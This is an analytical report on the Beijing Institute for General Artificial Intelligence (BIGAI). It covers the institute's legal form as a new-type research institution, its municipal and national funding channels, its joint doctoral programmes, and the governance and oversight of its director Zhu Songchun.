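# The funding, governance and legal status of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI)

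## What BIGAI is and what its legal status means

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (北京通用人工智能研究院, BIGAI) is a non-profit research institute in Beijing's Haidian district. It works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that matches or exceeds human cognitive ability on most tasks. Most large AI companies pursue AGI by training larger models on more data, whereas BIGAI draws on cognitive science and developmental psychology, under the slogan "small data, big tasks". Its showpiece is Tong Tong, a simulated young girl that the institute presents as a prototype of a general agent. *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), dates the institute's creation to late 2020 and describes AGI as its sole mission.

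Its founder and director is Zhu Songchun, a computer vision scientist who took his doctorate at Harvard in 1996 and joined the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2002. He moved back to China in September 2020. Peking University hired him to lead its own Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the South China Morning Post's *Artificial intelligence expert Zhu Songchun to return to China from US*, the university announced in the same statement that it was working with the city and the central government on a new and separate institute, in collaboration with other leading universities. That institute was BIGAI. Zhu now runs both, and holds chairs at Peking University and Tsinghua University, the two universities closest to BIGAI. (The similarly named Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, BAAI, is a different body.)

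### Who stands behind BIGAI

Descriptions of BIGAI name different backers. Peking University's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a page on the university's English website, lists the Beijing Municipal Government and China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) as supporters. It gives Peking University and Tsinghua a secondary role, as institutions that provide "collaboration and support".

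BIGAI and Harbin Institute of Technology gave a fuller account in a recruitment notice for doctoral students, *北京通用人工智能研究院与哈尔滨工业大学2025年联合培养博士生专项计划（“通计划”）招生简介*. They wrote that the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission (the Commission), the city's department for research policy, had "promoted the establishment" (推动成立) of BIGAI, under the guidance and support of the city's Communist Party committee and government. They listed the city, MOST and the Ministry of Education as joint supporters. A year later, BIGAI's brochure *迈向通用人工智能* (2026) ("Towards general artificial intelligence") used almost the same sentence. The one change was that the Commission now "supported" an institute that had won approval for its construction (获批建设).

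On the institute's English website, by contrast, BIGAI's *A Dedicated Team in Pursuit of Artificial General Intelligence* describes it as a non-profit "affiliated with" Peking University, Tsinghua and other academic institutions, and mentions no government body. An older English profile, Global Network for Innovation Services' *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes it as "powered by" the same two universities. The Chinese and English descriptions differ even within a single document. BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025), a bilingual repost of a feature that BIGAI sponsored in the journal *Science*, calls the institute a "new-type research institution" in Chinese and a "non-profit" in English. These terms are not equivalent, because the first is a category of Chinese science policy, while the second only describes what happens to any profit.

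"Supported by" is the weakest of these phrases. It could refer to a grant, a building or an introduction to the right office, and it leaves open who founded the institute. Peking University's page does show that the university, a close partner, regards BIGAI's public backing as both municipal and national. CSET, an outside observer, likewise described the institute as "established with state backing".

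The Harbin notice carries more weight because BIGAI signed it and it says the Commission was involved in creating the institute. That does not make the Commission the legal founder. Chinese registration practice uses 举办单位 (organising unit) for the body that sets up a public institution and 业务主管单位 (supervising unit) for the department that oversees a private non-profit. BIGAI uses neither term when describing itself. The "guidance" of the Party committee and government indicates political sponsorship but does not define any power. The later word "approved" means that somebody had to give permission, but BIGAI does not say who gave it, when, or under which rule.

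The other evidence suggests that BIGAI is a separate institution, although most English speakers would take "affiliated with" to mean a unit inside a university. Peking University announced it as a separate institute from the start. In its brochure, BIGAI says that professors' groups inside universities do the exploratory research, while new-type research institutions "outside the universities" (校外), such as BIGAI, build the integrated systems. In the doctoral programme with Harbin, the university enrols the students, keeps their personnel files and awards the degree, while BIGAI supplies a second supervisor and hosts the research, normally for at least two years. Affiliation in this sense means shared people, students and laboratories. The phrase does not indicate whether any university also put in capital or holds a founder's rights.

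### The new-type research institution in national policy

The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions* (2019) sets the national definition of a new-type research institution (新型研发机构). It is an independent legal person that focuses on scientific research, technological innovation and research services, with diversified investors, modern management, market-based operation and flexible employment. The ministry wanted to distribute research capacity more sensibly, supply industry with technology and move results out of the laboratory faster, which China's state-run laboratories had a poor record of doing.

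MOST listed five conditions that an institution should meet:

- independent legal personality and sound internal controls;
- a main business in basic or applied basic research, shared industrial technology, the transfer of results, or research services;
- the premises and equipment for that work;
- a capable research team with a reasonably stable structure;
- relatively stable income, from investors, technology contracts, government purchases of services or research projects.

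These tests are loose. The list in the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *关于促进新型研发机构发展的指导意见* (2019) opens with 一般应符合 ("should in general meet") and contains no minimum for staff, capital or spending. The ministry did not create a national certificate. It committed to keeping a database and carrying out follow-up evaluations, and left local science departments to coordinate, monitor and adjust the institutions in their own areas.

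The ministry was more definite about legal form. A new-type research institution may register as any one of three kinds of legal person, and the choice affects its owners, staff and taxes.

| | Private non-enterprise unit (民办非企业单位) | Public institution (事业单位) | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and profit | Funders may take no dividends; profits go mainly into running the institution and its research | A government department creates and leads it; non-profit | Shareholders own it; MOST encourages them to leave profits in the institution |
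| Staff posts | Ordinary employment contracts | Traditionally state-approved posts, though the staff are not civil servants | Ordinary employment contracts |
| Tax | If it qualifies, non-profit income tax relief, import tax relief, and income tax relief for staff who commercialise research | No separate tax provision in the guiding opinions | Extra deduction for research spending; further relief if it qualifies as a high-tech enterprise |
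| Registration and supervision | Civil affairs authorities, usually with a supervising government department | The register of public institutions, under the founding department | The company register |

The translator of the English version described these institutions as "not state-run", which is too broad because MOST allows them to be public institutions, which government departments create and lead. The ministry asked all three forms to adopt market-style hiring and pay, a real change for a traditional public institution with fixed posts. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's *上海市新型研发机构备案与绩效评价管理办法* (2025) specifies how far that change should go. A public institution falls within the category only if it has no administrative rank, no allotment of state-approved posts, and no limits on its job structure or total wage bill. Shanghai's terms do not determine the rules in Beijing,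 but they show that a body can legally belong to the state and still employ people much as a company does.

Under the guiding opinions, whoever runs an institution is responsible for it and whoever set it up can dissolve it, whatever form it takes (谁举办、谁负责，谁设立、谁撤销). MOST assigned this responsibility to the organising unit, which it explained as meaning the supervising department or the funder. That unit must secure the institution's operation and keep it from drifting into other fields. Whether a body "promoted", "supported" or "founded" BIGAI therefore matters, because the principle gives the power to close the institute to the body that legally established it, not to one that merely encouraged its creation.

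### Why the label is not a legal form

An institution's legal form determines who may own it, which register it appears in and what happens to its surplus. "New-type research institution" is an additional label given to a body that already has a legal form. It shows that science departments wish to encourage the body, and it makes the body eligible for certain kinds of support.

Chongqing's rules show how recognition is separate from legal form. Zhang (2020), reporting for the *Chongqing Daily*, described a scheme in which an institution first registers as a private non-enterprise unit, a public institution or a company, and then applies to the city for recognition. The city considers its registered capital, team, premises, research spending, market income and integrity record, and caps the number of institutions it recognizes. Recognition lasts three years. If it expires, the institution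 remains the same legal person, with the same staff contracts and debts.

The "new R&D institution" label also doesn't reveal an institute's legal form. Cheng, Jia and Hu (2024), in *Policy Analysis and Local Construction Practice of New R&D Institutions in China*, found that local governments mostly grant the label either by review or by simple filing, and that most holders are companies or public institutions. But in 2019 MOST specifically encouraged the private non-enterprise unit, so national policy and common practice suggest different legal forms for any given institute.

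### Beijing's own rules

Beijing introduced its own measures for "world-class" new-type research institutions in 2018, a year before MOST issued its guiding opinions. The Harbin notice and the 2026 brochure both call BIGAI a "non-profit world-class new-type research institution" (非营利性世界一流新型研发机构). Since "world-class new-type research institution" is also the name of the city's policy category, and the phrase appears next to the word "approved", it reads most naturally as a claim to have entered that category. BIGAI does not cite the 2018 measures or an approval decision, so the only support for the claim is statements by BIGAI and its partners.

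The city later wrote the category into local legislation. In 2023 it released for consultation a draft of the Beijing Municipal Government's *北京国际科技创新中心建设条例*, a regulation on building Beijing into an international centre for science and technology innovation. Article 29 of the draft committed the city to supporting world-class new-type research institutions. It described these as institutions that are headed by a leading scientist of strategic standing, follow international practice in their governance, draw on universities, companies and other institutes, and work on frontier science, shared key technologies or major state tasks. The draft gave them autonomy over their research decisions and directed the city's science department to classify them by function, field and stage of development for evaluation.

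BIGAI fits that description closely. Its brochure even describes Zhu as returning to China "as a strategic scientist in artificial intelligence". But the article describes a type of institution and contains no application procedure, threshold or list of members, so an institute could match the whole description without the city having admitted it to that category.

The municipal people's congress adopted the regulation on 25 January 2024, with 76 articles in seven chapters, down from 88 in eight in the draft. China Daily's *Beijing to welcome global sci-tech companies, talent, according to municipal people's congress* (2024) called it the first of its kind in China and gave 1 March as its effective date. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's official summary (2024), the adopted text keeps the core of the draft's provision, giving new-type research institutions more flexible arrangements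 for management, recruitment, investment, spending and intellectual property, and allowing them to take donations and subsidies. The regulation also encourages research universities to run joint postgraduate programmes with these institutions, the kind of arrangement BIGAI has with Harbin.

The summary covers new-type research institutions under a separate heading from universities and research institutes, companies, and non-governmental organisations. These headings overlap, since a new-type institution must take some legal form and the city announced no new kind of legal person for such institutions. The regulation took effect more than three years after BIGAI's creation, so the city cannot have first approved the institute under it. If the city approved BIGAI through a formal procedure in 2020, it more likely used the 2018 measures.

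The Beijing Municipal Government's *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026) puts the number of new-type R&D institutions in the city at just ten, working in fields that include quantum technology, brain science and artificial intelligence. It names only the oldest, the National Institute of Biological Sciences. BIGAI is plausibly one of the ten, given its field and how it describes itself, but the document does not confirm this.

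### BIGAI's registration

If BIGAI is what it says it is, it must have some legal form, because MOST's first condition is independent legal personality. Which form has not been established. No registration record has come to light, and the institute's brochure, its English website and the Harbin notice give no legal form, registering authority, supervising department, legal representative or start-up capital. Checking the official registers of public institutions, social organisations and companies should settle the question.

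The only registration details in the brochure are for the Beijing Society for General Artificial Intelligence (北京通用人工智能学会, BJAGI), a society with individual and corporate members. The city's Civil Affairs Bureau has approved it, and the Beijing Association for Science and Technology supervises it. Neither BJAGI's registration nor BAAI's legal form is evidence of BIGAI's legal status.

BIGAI's published description of itself as "non-profit" fits a private non-enterprise unit or a public institution better than a company, but it doesn't rule out a company, because MOST encourages companies to forgo dividends. Nor does it show which of the first two BIGAI is. A supervising department oversees a private non-enterprise unit, whose funders have no claim on its profits, whereas a government department creates and leads a public institution. Under MOST's guiding opinions, the head of an institution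 is "usually" its legal representative. At BIGAI that would be Zhu, but this is an inference from the rules for the category, not a recorded fact about the institute.

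## How public money and other resources reach BIGAI

No known source gives a total for BIGAI's public funding. CSET calls the institute state-backed but gives no figure, and the Harbin recruitment notice lists BIGAI's supporters without amounts. The city of Beijing publishes its science budget, so its money can be traced most of the way to institutes like BIGAI. National funding arrives by a different route and is harder to trace. BIGAI also receives resources other than money, notably its premises and the doctoral students who work there.

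### From the city budget to the Commission

Each year the city's finance bureau drafts a budget and the municipal people's congress votes on it. The bureau's head, Han Jie (韩杰, 2026), reports in *关于北京市2025年预算执行情况和2026年预算的报告* that city-level spending on science and technology was 45.05 billion yuan in 2025 and is planned to be 47.96 billion in 2026. This covers the municipal government's own budget, including transfers to its districts, but not money the districts raise and spend themselves.

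New-type research institutions share this money with national laboratories in Beijing, basic research, small technology firms, science parks and the large research facilities at Huairou, on the city's northern edge. Han did not say how much goes to each.

The city plans to spend 47.96 billion yuan on science in 2026. That is 6.5% more than the 45.05 billion it spent in 2025, when construction spending was unusually low, but slightly less than the 48.13 billion it had originally planned for that year. The detailed tables in the Beijing finance bureau's *北京市2025年预算执行情况和2026年预算* (2026) show that the city had set aside 4.5 billion yuan for science construction in 2025 and spent only 0.94 billion of it under that heading. It spent its overall construction budget in full, so the rest went to other headings or to the districts. Operating money is a better guide to what an institute might receive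 for salaries and research, and the city plans to increase it by 4.6%, to 45.86 billion.

The Commission's official duties include setting up, managing and serving new-type research institutions, so it is the most likely channel for the city's support to BIGAI. Its budget disclosure for 2026, *2026年度部门预算信息公开*, gives a total of 10.34 billion yuan, up 8.86% from 9.50 billion at the start of 2025.

| Budget figure | Billion yuan | What it covers |
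|---|---|---|
| City-level science spending, 2025 | 45.05 | Actual spending, of which 43.56 was the city's own operating money, 0.94 construction, 0.25 central government transfers and 0.30 transfers to districts |
| City-level science spending, 2026 | 47.96 | Plan |
| Commission budget, 2025 | 9.50 | Plan at the start of the year |
| Commission budget, 2026 | 10.34 | Plan, of which 8.89 is new city appropriations, 0.84 is carried over from 2025 and 0.61 is other income |

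The Commission's new appropriations equal less than a fifth of the city's planned science spending, so most of that spending goes through other parts of the municipal government. Some of it could reach BIGAI without appearing in the Commission's books. For example, the city might pay for a building from its investment budget.

A much smaller figure in the public accounts, 1.89 billion yuan, almost certainly covers only the Zhongguancun Science Park committee's own unit. The committee shares the Commission's office, and the figure is easy to mistake for the Commission's total because its source, the 2025 accounts titled *2025年度部门决算（公开）*, opens with the duties of the joint department and lists all 19 of its budget units. However, the statement of assets at the end refers only to the committee. It records 11 vehicles and four pieces of equipment worth a million yuan or more, while the Commission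 reported 39 vehicles and 124 such pieces of equipment at the same date. The 1.89 billion is also only a fifth of the joint department's budget for that year.

### From the Commission to BIGAI

The Commission listed more support for new-type research institutions among the reasons its spending would rise in 2026. It also listed higher staff costs, more money for the Beijing Natural Science Foundation (which awards the city's basic research grants), and new projects to commercialise research and improve contract drug manufacturing. It gave no amount for any of these. The net increase is 842 million yuan, so the institutions could have gained more than that between them if the Commission cut other programmes.

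The Commission can pass at most the full 10.34 billion yuan to BIGAI in 2026, unless the city adds money during the year. This limit is too high to indicate how much BIGAI receives, because the published total would be the same whether BIGAI received fifty million yuan or a billion.

Dividing the Commission's budget by the number of institutes doesn't give a reliable figure for BIGAI either. The city counts ten new-type R&D institutions, and a tenth of the budget would be about a billion yuan, but the budget also covers the natural science foundation, company projects and the Commission's own staff. Even an exact total for the ten would give a poor estimate for any one of them, since an institute that breeds laboratory animals or cools quantum processors has very different costs from one that mostly writes software.

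The Commission's budget covers 19 units, mostly service centres and grant offices, and BIGAI isn't one of them. The budget also includes no subsidies to affiliated units (对附属单位补助支出). Any support for BIGAI from this budget should therefore fall under project spending, which accounts for 10.00 billion yuan, or almost 97% of the total. Even stable support, meaning multi-year funding for an institution as a whole, probably appears in the accounts as a project.

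A project for BIGAI or for its category should be listed in the table of performance targets that the Commission annexes for its projects. Procurement notices are less promising because a grant to support an institute is not a purchase. The Commission's planned procurement for 2026 is also only 147 million yuan, about 1.4% of its budget. A notice might show the Commission buying a particular service from BIGAI, but it would not show the institute's core funding.

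BIGAI's absence from the list of budget units shows only that the Commission does not budget for BIGAI as one of its own subordinate bodies, so the list does not establish the institute's legal form.

### Spending freedom and evaluation

BIGAI's funding terms most likely come from the Beijing measures of 2018. In May 2026, the Beijing Municipal Government briefly described three features of the arrangements for its new-type institutions: long-term and stable support for researchers, more freedom to choose research directions and use research funds, and evaluation by milestones over a long cycle.

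Each of these departs from conventional research grants, which support one project for a few years and traditionally fix how much can be spent on equipment, travel or staff. An institute with stable support can hire people for longer than a single grant lasts, and one with control over its funds can move money when an experiment fails. Milestone reviews measure a programme's progress against agreed points, which suits work that may produce few papers for several years. BIGAI is a good candidate for this kind of funding because an integrated general agent like Tong Tong takes many teams a long time to build.

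The city's description, however, does not specify the length of the funding period or the evaluation cycle, the evaluators, or the consequences of missing a milestone. It also covers BIGAI's category of institution as a whole, so BIGAI's own agreement with the city, if there is one, could be more generous or more restrictive.

Municipal money also comes with ordinary financial controls. Han defined performance management as setting targets and assessing a project before it gets money, then monitoring it, evaluating it and using the results. In 2025 the city extended advance assessment to all large new projects. It also evaluated 84 existing spending policies and adjusted a billion yuan as a result. For 2026 Han promised to finish evaluating all existing spending policies and to tie the results more closely to budgets.

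These controls are hard to reconcile with long-term support. The city votes its budget annually, and it is moving towards zero-based budgeting, in which officials justify each item afresh instead of starting from last year's amount. An institute that expects steady funding for several years has reason to worry about this change. So far the city has announced pilots of full zero-based review at five units, in fields such as education, health, culture, sport and the courts, but it did not list science. The most plausible arrangement for BIGAI is a long scientific review alongside yearly financial reporting by the Commission, but this is an inference from two sets of general rules.

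### National grants and the role of MOST

MOST's guiding opinions leave each institution's upkeep to its organising unit, so a place in the national category brings no automatic money from the ministry. MOST wrote the national policy and is listed among BIGAI's supporters, but neither fact shows that it pays for the institute.

The Harbin notice contains the best available hint of national project money. BIGAI and Harbin Institute of Technology told applicants that doctoral students would work on:

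- national and local science and technology programmes;
- national and local natural science funds;
- research tasks that BIGAI sets itself;
- joint-laboratory projects;
- joint tasks with universities and industry.

The notice gives no grant numbers or amounts, and some of the grants may belong to Harbin, since every student has a supervisor at each institution. The notice also mentions tasks that BIGAI sets itself. BIGAI needs its own money to run these, which fits with stable support from the city.

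The Commission also manages the Beijing Natural Science Foundation, whose office is one of its 19 budget units. It may therefore be able to fund BIGAI both by supporting the institute as a whole and by awarding its researchers competitive grants.

The rules for one large national scheme show how hard it would be to add up the public money reaching BIGAI. *国家重点研发计划资金管理办法* (Ministry of Finance and MOST, 2025) governs funding in China's National Key R&D Programme, which supports research on national priorities. Central government may pay its share before the work, as a pre-subsidy (前补助), or after it, as a post-subsidy (后补助). A project may combine this with local government money, the institution's own contribution, finance capital and other private sources, so its announced value can be much higher than the central grant. If BIGAI met its own contribution out of municipal support, adding the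 project's full value to the city's funding would count that money twice.

Chinese researchers usually cite grant numbers in their acknowledgements, so BIGAI's papers are a natural place to trace national grants. A grant number can identify the programme, but it does not prove that the money went to BIGAI, because many of the institute's researchers also work at universities. A grant cited in one of Zhu's papers, for example, could belong to BIGAI, Peking University or Tsinghua. The award record is stronger evidence because it lists the lead institution and its partners.

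Central transfers made up only 0.25 billion of the 45.05 billion yuan in the city's science spending in 2025, so any substantial central government funding for BIGAI probably arrives as direct grants rather than through the city budget.

### Premises and equipment

CSET reported that BIGAI has premises for a staff of 1,000. This is the best published indication of the scale its backers had in mind, but it does not show how many people work there, who owns the building or whether BIGAI pays market rent. Below-market rent in Haidian, one of China's most expensive districts for technology companies, would be a considerable subsidy even without a cash payment.

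Beijing has planned, and may have built, an innovation park for general artificial intelligence that seems a suitable home for BIGAI. The municipal government announced the park in 2022, to be located in Zhongguancun Science City, the technology area centred on Haidian. It was expected to open by the end of 2024, with almost 100,000 square metres of floor space, a little over half of it above ground. The plan included a computing centre to support a cloud platform, space for start-ups, and rental offices with laboratories for research institutions and AI companies.

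The subject and district match BIGAI's, but the announcement does not mention the institute, and many other tenants could rent offices there. A lease or an official address would establish a link. Without one, the park should not count as support for BIGAI, nor should its floor area be attributed to the institute.

The contents of the institute's premises are better documented. BIGAI and Harbin advertised seven laboratories, a data collection platform, a 3D simulation platform, robot hardware and a cluster of high-performance graphics processors, the chips used to train most AI models. Again, the notice does not specify whether BIGAI bought the equipment, rents it or uses somebody else's.

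Spending by large AI companies is a poor guide to BIGAI's computing costs, because BIGAI's research programme takes a different approach. According to CSET, Zhu rejects large language models partly because he considers them economically infeasible. If his "small data" approach works as he intends, BIGAI should need less computing power than a company that trains the largest models. Zhu has made this argument to officials, and has also compared the project's strategic importance, to the same officials, to "two bombs, one satellite", the state programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. CSET did not report what funding followed from this argument for national priority.

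### Joint doctoral places

A new institute depends on universities to enrol doctoral students, so it cannot easily get them with money alone. The 2025 Harbin scheme shows how the institute and the university share the costs.

The plan was to admit six doctoral students in mechanical engineering, computer science, mathematics and physics. They would pay tuition to Harbin and live in university accommodation while taking courses there, then move to BIGAI for their research and thesis. The doctorate normally takes four years, or five for students who enter straight from a bachelor's degree. BIGAI offered a stipend, meal and commuting allowances, bonuses for strong performers, and a housing subsidy during the research phase. Students from outside Beijing could also claim travel costs.

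BIGAI pays part of the cost and in return has some influence over the students' work. Thesis topics must follow the institute's research plans, and both supervisors must agree to each topic. Six students staying for the usual minimum of two years each would give BIGAI twelve years of doctoral research in total. The institute may offer the best of them jobs afterwards.

This may also explain part of the Ministry of Education's role. The ministry controls how many doctoral students Chinese universities may admit, so it could help BIGAI considerably by granting partner universities extra places. The notice does not show that it did so here. The type of enrolment depends on what Harbin allocates, and six was the planned intake rather than a count of students who arrived.

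### Income from companies

Under national policy, new-type research institutions are supposed to earn some of their own money. CSET noted in the introduction to its translation of MOST's guiding opinions that these institutions have income besides government funding and that their researchers may profit from their inventions. The chance to profit gives researchers a reason to look for buyers. Institutions can earn money from technology contracts, licences and spin-off companies.

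The Harbin notice mentions joint-laboratory projects and industry tasks, which suggests that companies take part in BIGAI's research. Companies in joint laboratories often contribute money, but they may equally contribute equipment, data or engineers. The notice names no company and gives no contract value, and no documented figure for BIGAI's commercial income or spin-off proceeds has been found.

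The city could also support BIGAI's work by investing in any companies the institute creates. Han reported that eight new municipal investment funds had put 25.7 billion yuan into 290 projects. Such funds generally take shares in companies, so they could back a BIGAI spin-off much more easily than a non-profit institute. The money would belong to the company and would become income for BIGAI only if the institute sold shares, licensed technology or received a share of the profits.

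## Who runs BIGAI and who can overrule them

Zhu Songchun, BIGAI's director, is its only senior officeholder whose position is well documented. Under the national design for new-type research institutions, the director is subordinate to a council, and a Party organisation works inside the institute. In Beijing, the Commission must also manage such institutions. Much less is known about how far any of these bodies constrains Zhu in practice.

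### The standard chain of decision

We did not find the text of Beijing's 2018 measures, whose governance articles most likely apply to BIGAI. The best substitute is the guiding opinions from the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), which local governments may adapt. The article on councils covers only institutions with several kinds of investor, and even then only "in principle". Beijing could have organised an institute quite differently if it was the only funder.

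| Body | What it decides | MOST's rule | At BIGAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council (理事会) | Chooses the director, amends the charter, and approves plans, budgets and pay | Article 5 | No member list found |
| Director (院长) | Runs research and daily management, and carries out the council's resolutions | Article 5 | Zhu Songchun |
| Advisory committee | Makes no decisions; advises on strategy, major scientific questions, research integrity and ethics | Article 5 | None found |
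| Party organisation | Gives political guidance and ensures that the Party's leadership is carried out | Article 6 | None found |
| Organising unit (the supervising department or funder) | Secures the institute's operation and keeps it to its field; whoever established the institute can dissolve it | Article 3 | Not identified; the Commission is the likeliest candidate |

The council has the most direct power to overrule a director. Its members should include funders, experts from the field and representatives of the institution. They can reject a budget or replace the director. Otherwise, the director has wide discretion, because MOST wants these institutions to pick their own research topics, open and close research units, and move staff and equipment between them. The advisory committee cannot veto these decisions.

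How the balance works at a given institute depends on its charter (章程). MOST expects the charter to set out the council's duties and composition, how its chair and members are appointed, and the institute's main sources of funds. BIGAI's charter would therefore cover most of the questions in this section, but no copy has been found. This does not necessarily mean that BIGAI has broken a rule, since MOST encourages but does not require institutions to publish important matters and annual reports.

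The Party's role is less clear. MOST gave the Party organisation a broad mission but no specific vote on budgets, appointments or research. Its influence in practice may depend on the kind of institute. In *借鉴企业管理核心理念，健全中国科研院所治理体系*, a 2025 article on the governance of Chinese research institutes, Xu Qiang, Ding Shuai and Liu Zhengkun reported that state-owned institutes mostly have a director who works under the leadership of a Party committee, while institutes outside state ownership mostly have a director under a council. They wanted councils or strategic committees to play a larger part, with the Party committee still setting the overall direction.

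BIGAI's legal form is unknown, so it could follow either pattern. If it is a conventional state-owned institute, a Party secretary might have as much say as Zhu, or more. If it is a private non-profit, it would still not be free of the Party. The English translator of MOST's opinions noted that a large enough non-profit of this kind will almost certainly have Party members who answer to Party superiors.

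### BIGAI's known leadership

BIGAI's 2026 brochure includes a full-page biography of Zhu and a welcome letter signed by him, but it names no deputy director, council member or Party secretary. Because the brochure is recruitment material, these omissions do not show that the posts are vacant or that BIGAI has no council or Party organization. Dong Le has reportedly served as executive deputy director, but no document found so far confirms who holds the post now.

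BIGAI describes its work more by platform than by department. It has teams building an operating system for intelligent agents (TongOS), a programming language (TongPL), a simulator in which agents train (TongSim) and a set of tests (TongTest). There is no documentation of who heads each team, or of whether the heads can commit money or only direct research. CSET reported that BIGAI had recruited some 30 top scientists educated at leading American and British research universities, and described the core of the project as an elite team managed by Zhu.

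The brochure also promotes six ventures, in computing services, robot "brains", chips, robot faces, touch sensors and a platform for one-person companies. One of them has raised more than a billion yuan. BIGAI does not disclose what stake it or Zhu holds in any of them. This matters because a director with a personal interest in a company should not be the only person deciding what the institute licenses to it. A council would be the natural body to handle such a conflict.

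### What the Commission can do

One short sentence in the Commission's official list of duties makes it responsible for setting up, managing and serving new-type research institutions (筹建、管理及服务). This is consistent with BIGAI's own account that the Commission promoted its establishment. The Commission does not define "managing", which could mean anything from approving a director to collecting annual statistics.

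The listed duties do not include appointing the head of an institute. The Commission could still influence the choice if it has a seat on the council, as MOST wants funders to have, or if it is BIGAI's supervising department, but neither arrangement is documented.

A supervising department has a say in whether a research institute in Beijing may award its own professional ranks, which affect researchers' pay and careers. The Beijing Municipal Human Resources and Social Security Bureau's *北京市科研机构专业技术职务自主评聘管理办法* requires an institute's leaders to agree on the plan collectively and obtain the department's consent before applying to the bureau. The bureau and the department then assess the institute together. New-type research institutions may follow the same procedure but do not have to. The rules do not cover the choice of director.

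The Commission probably has the most influence over BIGAI through funding. It manages the city's science programmes and has a mandate to assess and regulate project funds, so it could delay a payment or decline to renew support without replacing the institute's leadership. If BIGAI depends heavily on the city, the threat of losing money may be enough to change a research plan, but the extent of that dependence is unknown, as the previous section explained.

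The Commission runs Beijing's system for supervising and evaluating research, and MOST allows local governments to adjust an institution's support according to its results. MOST also says that institutions that break the rules on research funds, ethics or integrity will be held accountable under the law. Officials could therefore intervene after either a poor scientific review or a finding of misconduct. No published evaluation of BIGAI or record of a sanction against it has been found.

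However, under the same list of duties, the Commission must also do more overall coordination and less "micro-management" (减少微观管理), and give research bodies more control over their own work. The Beijing Municipal Government also presents researchers' freedom to choose their directions as a strength of its ten new-type institutions. An official could therefore set BIGAI a milestone and withhold money if it missed it without going against the city's stated policy, but rewriting its research programme line by line would go against that policy.

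### Zhu's overlapping posts

Zhu runs BIGAI and Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He is also dean of the university's School of Intelligence Science and Technology and director of a national key laboratory that BIGAI and the university founded in 2023. He has no recorded administrative post at Tsinghua.

Zhu should answer to a different superior in each job. At BIGAI this would be the council, if the institute follows the national design, and at Peking University it is the university's leadership. Peking University's *Professor Zhu Song-Chun appointed dean of PKU Institute for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) records that an executive vice president and a vice president attended the working conference when he took over that institute in September 2020, and that one of them briefed him on its achievements over the past year. Zhu was joining an existing university body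 with its own chain of command while building BIGAI outside it.

The national government is involved through the joint laboratory, whose full name is the National Key Laboratory of Cross-Media General Artificial Intelligence (跨媒体通用人工智能全国重点实验室). "Cross-media" means that it combines vision, sound and language. MOST approved the laboratory, whose stated purposes include serving major national needs. This connects the ministry to Zhu's work more firmly than its place on BIGAI's list of supporters does. It does not show that the ministry can direct BIGAI as a whole, because the laboratory is a joint project and BIGAI also does other work.

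These links let people move easily between the organisations. Since 2021 Peking University and Tsinghua have run undergraduate programmes in general artificial intelligence, called Tong Classes, which Zhu set up. BIGAI helps to train the Peking University students and describes a path "from Tong Class to BIGAI". One Peking University undergraduate, Geng Haoran, worked on robot vision as a BIGAI intern and said the institute's robots and Zhu's guidance had helped. At Tsinghua the Tong Class belongs to the Department of Automation, which also runs a municipal robotics laboratory with BIGAI. The doctoral scheme described in the previous section extends the same arrangement to other universities, and the Ministry of Education has supported it since 2023.

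Research agendas can move between the same institutions. Zhu heads university bodies that explore ideas and also BIGAI, which combines them into a single system. BIGAI expects joint laboratories with companies to take the results to industry. Zhu can start a line of work at Peking University, give it to students in the joint laboratory and have BIGAI's engineers build on it, without persuading another institute's director. This is an advantage for a project that needs vision, language, reasoning and robotics to work together.

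Zhu's dual role also makes it hard to tell who is responsible for what. If BIGAI and Peking University negotiate over staff time or patents, he has a senior role on both sides. MOST says a contract between the two parties should govern university staff who work part-time at a new-type institution, but a contract protects each side best when different people represent them. It is not known whether anyone other than Zhu signs for either side.

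BIGAI's results are also hard to assess separately. BIGAI sponsored and reposted the *Science* feature on Tong Tong, which presented the institute's advances and those of both Peking University bodies that Zhu heads as one body of work. To assess what the city's money had bought, an evaluator at the Commission would have to separate BIGAI's part from the university's. The university and MOST could also each count the same result. Several organisations thus have partial control over Zhu, but none is documented as overseeing all of this work.

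### State direction or a founder's agenda?

There are two competing accounts of who sets BIGAI's course. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) presents China's pursuit of AGI as a state-directed project. Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, traces the goal from the 2017 national AI plan, through a 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping urged scientists into AI's "uncharted zones", to the State Council's August 2025 plan for spreading AI across the economy. Johnson describes BIGAI as an early local step in this history, an institute "tasked with" basic research on general agents.

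On the other account, Zhu arrived with a scientific programme and persuaded the state to pay for it. CSET's finding that Zhu compared the project's importance to "two bombs, one satellite" before high-level state bodies fits this account well, though CSET's summary does not name those bodies. Zhu can also advocate for the programme regularly as a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the country's top political advisory body.

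Johnson is convincing on the goal, because Chinese leaders wanted breakthroughs in basic AI research before BIGAI existed, and Beijing backed an institute devoted to them. BIGAI names the "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制) as its organisational model, the same term Johnson uses for how the state mobilises laboratories and companies. Johnson's evidence about BIGAI itself is weaker. It rests on a 2023 page from Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Zhu heads, and repeats the official formula about "guidance and support". That formula shows political backing but is little evidence of who chose the research.

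BIGAI wants values, not data, to drive its agents, while the main Chinese and American AI companies took the data-driven approach. Its method is therefore a better test of who sets its research direction. CSET concluded that BIGAI avoids very large language models "by choice". According to the *Science* feature, Zhu built a large annotated image dataset in 2005 and helped pioneer data-driven methods, then decided that they were not enough for real intelligence. If that account is right, the approach came from his own research rather than an instruction from Beijing.

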